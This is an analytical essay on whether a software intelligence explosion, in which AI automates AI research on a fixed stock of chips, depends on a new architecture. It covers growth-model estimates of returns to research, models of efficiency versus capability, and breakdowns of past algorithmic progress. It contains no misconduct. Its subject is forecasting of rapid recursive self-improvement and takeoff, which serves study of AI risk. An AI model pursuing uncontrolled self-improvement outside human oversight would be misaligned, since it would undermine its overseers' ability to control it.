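# Does a software intelligence explosion depend on undiscovered AI architectures, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

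## What is a software intelligence explosion, and what would count as a new architecture?

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Each improvement makes AI systems better at research, so the next one arrives sooner, without outside help such as extra human researchers or new data centres. People who study the idea disagree about whether gradual improvements to today's models could sustain this process, or whether it would need a kind of AI design that nobody has found yet.

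### Good's argument and the modern definition

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument works only if this step repeats, which Good left implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the repetition, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research.

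"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that new ideas may get harder to find, and that a missing input (human judgement, computing power, data) may hold up the whole loop. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. This loop runs forever, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. So whether a feedback loop produces an explosion depends on whether each round adds enough research ability to overcome the growing difficulty of the next. Economists' growth models express this balance in a single number.

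Good wrote about "machines" without separating the chips from the programs that run on them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the nonprofit research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chips. The loops have very different delays, since training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if only the software loop ran. They hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, not because they expect chip supplies to stand still, and they note that continued hardware growth would make an explosion more likely.

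Definitions of an intelligence explosion vary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs. This weaker condition is more useful here, since Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

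Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completes at Anthropic, an AI company, with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, which makes the question relevant in late 2026. An acceleration could grow directly out of that trend if gradual improvements to such systems can sustain the loop of AI improving AI, but not if the loop needs a new design that people or AI systems must first discover.

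### How a language model works, and what compute buys

Large language models are at the core of today's leading AI systems. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using stored numbers called parameters. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

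Nearly all these models use or build on the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. An architecture specifies which computations a model performs, in what order, and how they connect. In each transformer layer, a step called attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions, using weights that the model computes afresh for each token. A smaller network then processes each position separately. Two models can share an architecture and still differ in their data, their training and the chips they run on.

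Training sets a model's parameters. In the basic form of training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Running a finished model, which researchers call inference, produces output without changing the parameters. Both use compute, the number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers also use compute to test ideas, often on models much smaller than the final one, and this is called experiment compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these three uses.

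The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on how efficient the software is. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as current models do. If better software halved that requirement, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers.

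Effective compute measures this kind of gain by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A training method that needs half the operations for the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip. The usual measure of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements between 2019 and 2026 together cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700.

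Progress involves more than efficiency. Eth and Davidson distinguish doing the same thing with less computing power from doing things that earlier systems did badly or could not do at all. The two overlap, because a developer who can train more efficiently can also train a larger and more capable model. Ord remarks that models of the feedback loop that track only efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", and he treats them as something of a lower bound. The distinction is especially important for architectures because the main benefit of a new design might be an ability that no number of more efficient copies of the old one would have.

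Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human AI researchers to far surpassing people in most fields. Guesses vary widely. In the slow scenario in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a transition of days or weeks plausible.

### What "software" includes

In this debate "software" means almost everything that affects AI progress other than the amount and quality of hardware. Eth and Davidson and Chan and colleagues draw up slightly different lists, but between them they cover:

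- the architecture of the network;
- the training method, meaning the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and the many settings that go with it;
- the data, including examples that AI systems generate and the practice environments in which they learn;
- post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions or works through problems;
- tools and techniques at run time, such as better prompts, access to a web browser, more computing time per answer, or "scaffolding" that links several model calls into an agent.

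Architecture is one entry among five, and it may not have mattered most. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, raises the possibility that most software progress has come from better data. Chan and colleagues also count entirely new paradigms as software, so an undiscovered architecture falls within the definition of a software intelligence explosion. The dispute is over whether the explosion could happen without one, not whether one could turn up during it. Eth and Davidson's analysis is based on "business as usual" improvements feeding back into themselves, with no sudden jump in capability.

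### How new is new?

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks people who say that AI needs a new paradigm how big a change they mean. The answers range from replacing one component to adopting a different theory of learning.

The mildest kind of architectural change alters a single component. Vectors tend to grow or shrink as they pass through many layers, so transformers include a normalisation step that rescales them. Early transformers subtracted the average of a vector's numbers and then divided by their spread. Many later ones skip the subtraction, which saves compute and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Changes like this seem to add up to little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the set of changes that separates an early transformer from a modern one. Multiplying their separate gains predicts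 a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5, but the changes delivered 1.3 when combined.

The standard example of a changed architecture is the move from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. The transformer replaces this memory with direct access from every position to the earlier ones, which also allows training to process all the positions in a text at once. In the same experiments, the gain was about 6× for very small training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, which extrapolates to about 91× at the compute used to train the original transformer. A gain that changes with the amount of training compute is called scale-dependent. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling students that there is another architecture still to be found,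 with as large an advantage over the transformer as the transformer had over the LSTM.

The way a model learns can change without a change in its architecture. A recent example is reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Forethought notes call this probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, and it did not require replacing the transformer.

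More radical proposals would replace the learning process altogether. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, expects powerful AI to come from an algorithm closer to the one in the human brain. Such an AI would learn a new job by figuring it out, as people do. One reader objected that developers of current models expect much the same thing, since either process ends with a system that can do the job. Byrnes replied that, to get an AI to run a restaurant, these developers would fine-tune it on files collected from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant for practice, and no human restaurant owner has ever done either. The objection seems right about the end result, but the time and money needed to reach it can differ a lot. As Byrnes pointed out, gathering the data can be slow or expensive, and sometimes the data does not exist.

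Some designs are hard to classify. Mixture-of-experts models change the layout by passing each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, but most people still call them transformers. By Dubach's count, over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use this design. The transformer also had forerunners, since researchers had added attention to recurrent networks several years earlier. The term "undiscovered architecture" fits best when no obvious series of small, separately useful changes leads from current models to the new design. A new way of learning is not strictly an architecture, but the question should include it because people who say that AI needs a "new paradigm" often have one in mind.

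### Three meanings of "depends"

The claim that a software intelligence explosion depends on a new architecture could mean that the explosion needs one to start, to keep accelerating, or to become extreme. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

On the first reading, current designs will never do AI research well enough for the loop to begin. Good held something close to this view. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Among today's researchers, Yann LeCun thinks the first human-level general AI may use deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) but will not be a language model, while Gary Marcus expects it to use deep learning plus something else.

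Astral Codex Ten argues that even if a software intelligence explosion needs a new architecture, the delay could be short. The essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the typical wait for the next event equals the time since the last one, with a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that time. Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, it gives the same chance within about five years. The essay treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers keeps growing. An estimate from a single past interval is weak, but it is enough to show that needing a new architecture doesn't necessarily mean a long delay.

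On the second reading, today's designs could start the loop but not sustain it. Automated researchers would use up the easy improvements, each new one would take more effort than the last, and progress would slow unless a new architecture opened up fresh ones. This worry has some basis, because estimates of how hard improvements are to find rely on data from years when compute was growing fast. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains that look like pure software may have needed that growth, and those gains would be smaller with a fixed stock of chips. The Forethought notes accept the premise but argue that the effect could go in either direction, because the improvements available at future scales of compute may be quite unlike those of the past. Even a new architecture might not restore progress. A review described by Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found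 that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and a fixed stock of chips would limit that compute.

On the third reading, an explosion could start and continue with familiar designs, but the most dramatic versions would require new ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) takes this view. Its simulations suggest that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily run at more than three times the recent pace and might exceed ten times, but would not reach thirty times "absent a major paradigm shift". Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress at that rate would take thirty tenfold increases. The paper guesses that software has only six to sixteen left before it reaches its limits. To make thirty years of progress in one, AI would have to improve enormously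 without relying on more effective compute, and the paper considers a paradigm shift the more likely way for that to happen. The simulations assume smooth trends and do not model such a shift, so they give a rough ceiling for familiar kinds of improvement but no estimate of how far a new paradigm would exceed it.

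## When would AI research speed itself up without a new architecture?

AI research speeds itself up when research ability grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement takes. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which progress is measured in "papers" and the number of chips stays fixed. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

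If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the waits are 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows if it takes more. The papers in this example could contain small adjustments to the transformer or a replacement for it.

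### The law of motion

Economists describe this balance with a law of motion, an equation for how fast a quantity changes. Charles Jones introduced the standard one in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and Forethought applies it to AI software:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, R is the research effort going into it at a given moment, a is a constant, and dS/dt is the speed at which software improves. Any kind of improvement counts as doubling S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI on the same chips.

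The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers trying the same ideas or having to wait for one another's results. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of research. At 0.6, the value Forethought uses, doubling the number raises the pace by only about 50%.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the proportional growth rate, a × R^λ × S^(−β). If research effort stays constant and β is 0.25, each doubling of software lowers this growth rate by about 16%.

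In ordinary research, R depends on how many people a company hires. Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, as in the toy example. Replacing R with S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

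The same ratio, r = λ/β, is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Summed over time, S^β grows in proportion to accumulated effort, discounted for duplication. When effort grows steadily, doubling the cumulative total multiplies S^β by 2^λ, and therefore S by 2^(λ/β). If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as good.

Eth and Davidson defend this form of the equation by arguing that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that each idea tends to bring a proportional gain. They add that in many industries costs fall by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles. But they also list the formula among the assumptions that could overturn their whole analysis if wrong.

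### What a given r does to the pace

Forethought derives from the law of motion that each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour suddenly doubles. In the simple version above, p equals λ. Forethought sets p lower, at 0.3 with a range from 0.15 to 0.6, because research needs experiments as well as thinking.

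If p is 0.5, towards the upper end of that range, and r is 1.2, the exponent is 0.5 × (1/1.2 − 1), or about −0.083, so each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, the doubling time falls to 56% of its starting value. If r is instead 0.8, the exponent is +0.125 and each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, so after ten doublings the doubling time is about 2.4 times its starting value.

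| r | Doubling time after ten doublings | Total time for the ten, in units of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 238% of the start | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.2 | 56% | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 18% | 5.2 |

In these numbers, the threshold at 1 looks less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. The first thousandfold improvement takes about twice as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2, and the paths separate widely only if r keeps its value for much longer. Progress can also be fast in a "fizzle", where r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

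The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant, because software must have some limit. Forethought's simulations lower r by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on. An acceleration could therefore begin with familiar designs and still end well before software reached its limit. The straight-line decline is a guess, and Forethought says it could be badly wrong in either direction.

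### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both grow steadily, the law of motion implies that this ratio equals λ/β, which is r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats this as a rough method and also fits statistical models that allow for noise and sudden jumps. It applies these methods to several kinds of software. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extends the work to language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

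| Type of software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.3–3.1 |
| Image recognition | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a game) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
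| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |

The chess range is a 95% interval and the others are 90% intervals. Most of the central estimates are above 1, and so is the whole range for language models. That would be good evidence for an explosion if paper counts measured research effort well, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that they do. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network. That idea owes a lot to research on image recognition, which a count of papers on language leaves out.

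They therefore tried a second measure, which combines OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort halves the estimate for language models and moves it below the threshold. The second measure also has a gap, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. If effort outside the leading companies grew more slowly, the true r would be higher.

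A more basic problem is that in many of the cases Erdil and colleagues studied, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Since nobody believes that research is useless, the records are probably too short and noisy to show how much it matters. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 from this work and allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

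Getting from these records to a world of automated research takes further judgement. Forethought starts from the image-recognition figure of 1.4 and adjusts it in six steps:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
- It raises the result to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
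- It lowers it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing.
- It lowers it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware.
- It subtracts 0.5 for progress that people will have used up by about 2030, which leaves 1.2.
- It puts a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around the result.

Without the doubling in the first step, the remaining adjustments would end at about 0.6. Forethought bases the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and calls such conversions speculative. It also checks its estimate by counting only gains in running efficiency, which gives 1 to 2, but this check leaves out the three downward adjustments. Eth and Davidson reach similar numbers with a simpler calculation. Their best guess is 1 to 4 based on past trends, and 0.5 to 2 once they allow for a fixed stock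 of chips. Ho and Whitfill make a larger allowance for fixed experiment compute, dividing every estimate by about three, which puts them all below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also question whether the law of motion applies here. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no upper limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what extra researchers can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

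All these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. They put the return to research at about 1 and find that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. On those figures, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is 9% per point, and the engineers' figure is probably too high. So the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

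### More researchers or more capable ones?

Measuring research ability with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work AI does per unit of compute. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient.

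The model assumes that research tasks complement one another, so more of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed comes to limit overall progress. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips supply the same total labour, now spread across more tasks. Progress then slows because a fixed population of researchers faces increasingly hard problems.

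An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Let A be the general level of AI technology. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η (eta), while the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). The symbol σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. With λ and β as before, the two conditions are:

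Efficiency returns: λη / β > 1

Capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the earlier requirement that r be above 1, with η translating better technology into more AI labour. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because AI's work can then make up for more of what only people can do. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, but the human share has to shrink fast enough.

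Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by pooling four measures of how quickly AI becomes cheaper at a fixed level of performance, which together give efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. He divides the logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, and gets 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the threshold of 2 that must be exceeded for progress to accelerate.

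Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the data he uses, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to compute. He then uses the times people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how work divides between short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

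METR's tasks are an imperfect stand-in for AI research because they have clear goals and automatic scoring. They are also short. The longest with a measured human time took 18.5 hours, so the calculation has to extrapolate to projects that last weeks. The calculation does have some room for error, since replacing the 60% figure with the lowest that Tadepalli considers, about 30%, would still leave capability returns at about 1.4.

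Uncertainty in the inputs gives wide ranges for both results. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs and found that:

- both conditions hold in 49% of draws, which count as explosions;
- only the capability condition holds in 37%;
- only the efficiency condition holds in 7%;
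- neither holds in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and he warns against reading it as the probability of one. He chose the ranges for the draws to cover the published evidence, much of which describes older AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The speed of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

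The four measures behind that input differ widely. One counts only training improvements whose benefit does not depend on the amount of compute, and by that measure efficiency grew just 9% a year between 2012 and 2023. Used alone, it would put efficiency returns near 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. The decline in the cost of running models of a given ability would put returns at about 1.4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether past gains needed growing compute.

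The model counts the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It may also understate acceleration, because it doesn't separately represent an AI that is better than the best human scientists at judging which research directions to pursue. Other forecasts treat such judgement as a major source of acceleration. Because the model always leaves some tasks to people, Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for a world in which AI research is fully automated.

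### What the models assume about architecture

None of these models represents an architecture. In them, software is one quantity, or two in Tadepalli's, that improves along a smooth curve. New paradigms count as software, so an estimate's trend already includes any that arrived during the years its data covers.

Chess is an example of this averaging. In 2020, the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, introduced methods based on neural networks, and the program's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues point out that a statistical model without jumps can give biased results in such cases, so some of their models allow jumps. But their estimate of r for chess is still a single number covering both the jump and the years of small improvements around it.

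Suppose research effort doubles eight times over some period while software doubles ten times. Then r is 1.25, and automated research would seem able to accelerate. But if three of the ten doublings came from one new architecture, the other improvements account for only seven, and r without the new architecture is about 0.9. (It would really be somewhat higher, since part of the effort went into finding the architecture.) So an r slightly above 1 shows that research could sustain an acceleration if breakthroughs kept arriving about as often, for the effort spent, as they did in the past, but it does not show that gradual improvement is enough.

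Forethought's simulations leave out paradigm shifts and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought therefore expects the simulations to understate the chances of both very small and very large explosions.

Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration could stall if AI improved only some parts of the software. Suppose two parts of a system each use half of its computing power, and AI can reduce only one part's use. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the system would be only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as with new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when architecture becomes the bottleneck.

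Recent data give some support to the view that gradual improvements can add up to large gains. The running-cost figure Tadepalli uses covers April 2024 to November 2025, when nearly all leading models still used or built on the transformer. Over that period, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year, the fastest improvement among his four measures. However, the evidence comes from a few open models over a short period, and compute was growing throughout.

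## How much past progress came from a few big design changes?

A much-quoted estimate of how fast AI software improves comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

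L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by letting each parameter and each token count for a fixed percentage more every year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so those percentages give the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

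At that pace, training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The sources of the 22,000-fold gain are also unclear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested some known improvements on small models and used published estimates for the others, but they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

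### Adding up the known improvements

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that undo one design choice at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The gains from individual choices were:

- 1.87× from normalising vectors before each attention step instead of after it;
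- 1.67× from AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, over a simpler one;
- 1.44× from a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text;
- 1.17× from a different formula inside the network's processing steps;
- 1.09× from the simplified normalisation that skips subtracting the average;
- less than 1.05× from changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training.

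Multiplying these gains together overstates the total improvement. Combined with the gain from replacing the LSTM, the separate estimates predict that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but when Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the difference was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

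They took three more gains from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The small-scale total would be misleading if some improvements gave larger gains in larger training runs. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C). For a scale-invariant improvement, f(C) is the same at every C.

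They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and recorded the best loss each design reached for a given amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the unavoidable loss, and the results then fell close to a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal makes the transformer's advantage, f(C), proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies that advantage by about 3.6. This fits the measured gaps of 7.9× at an easy target and 29× at a harder one that takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017 training runs, the advantage is about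 77× (an earlier version of the paper had 91×).

The changes made to the transformer since 2017 altered its exponent much less than the switch from the LSTM did. An early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible. If they had extrapolated it to 2023, as they did for the LSTM, the small gain from these changes would have roughly doubled.

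Gundlach and colleagues identify a second scale-dependent improvement, which is a change in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data rather than a change in architecture. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the first recommendation to the second reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. This assumes that developers followed the first recommendation and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

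The table below shows the gains extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The third column gives the number of times efficiency doubled, because doublings can be added together, unlike multipliers.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
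| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. Commentators often quote larger totals from earlier versions of the paper, such as 6,930× or more than 20,000×, but some of those totals are for later years or more compute. The scale-invariant part was also 2.6× in the version with the 6,930× total. Spread over eleven years, 2.6× is 9% a year, which is Tadepalli's lowest figure for efficiency progress.

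Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360× with the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues and find a remaining gap of 6.5×. The real gap is probably larger, because the 3,360× covers 2012 to 2023 while the 22,000× starts from 2014. At the 2.83× a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the earlier study, eleven years would give about 93,000×, or 28 times what they can explain.

Ho and colleagues had also estimated the transformer's contribution, at only 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. In their equation, the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage, so if its advantage kept growing after 2017, most of that growth would appear as general progress over time. They did try versions in which the exponents could change, and those fitted the data almost as well.

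### Progress compared with what?

If the benefit of an improvement grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Byrnes (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer was 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody changed the transformer in between. Efficiency then rose tenfold in seven years relative to the LSTM, or about 39% a year, but did not rise at all relative to the 2018 transformer.

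The effect is just as large in Gundlach and colleagues' own numbers. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Some of the software progress counted in estimates of r may have come from buying more chips, which made the transformer, introduced in 2017, more valuable. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the gains.

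### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM in these experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponents without fixing the lines to any measured point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated is more robust than the estimate of the total.

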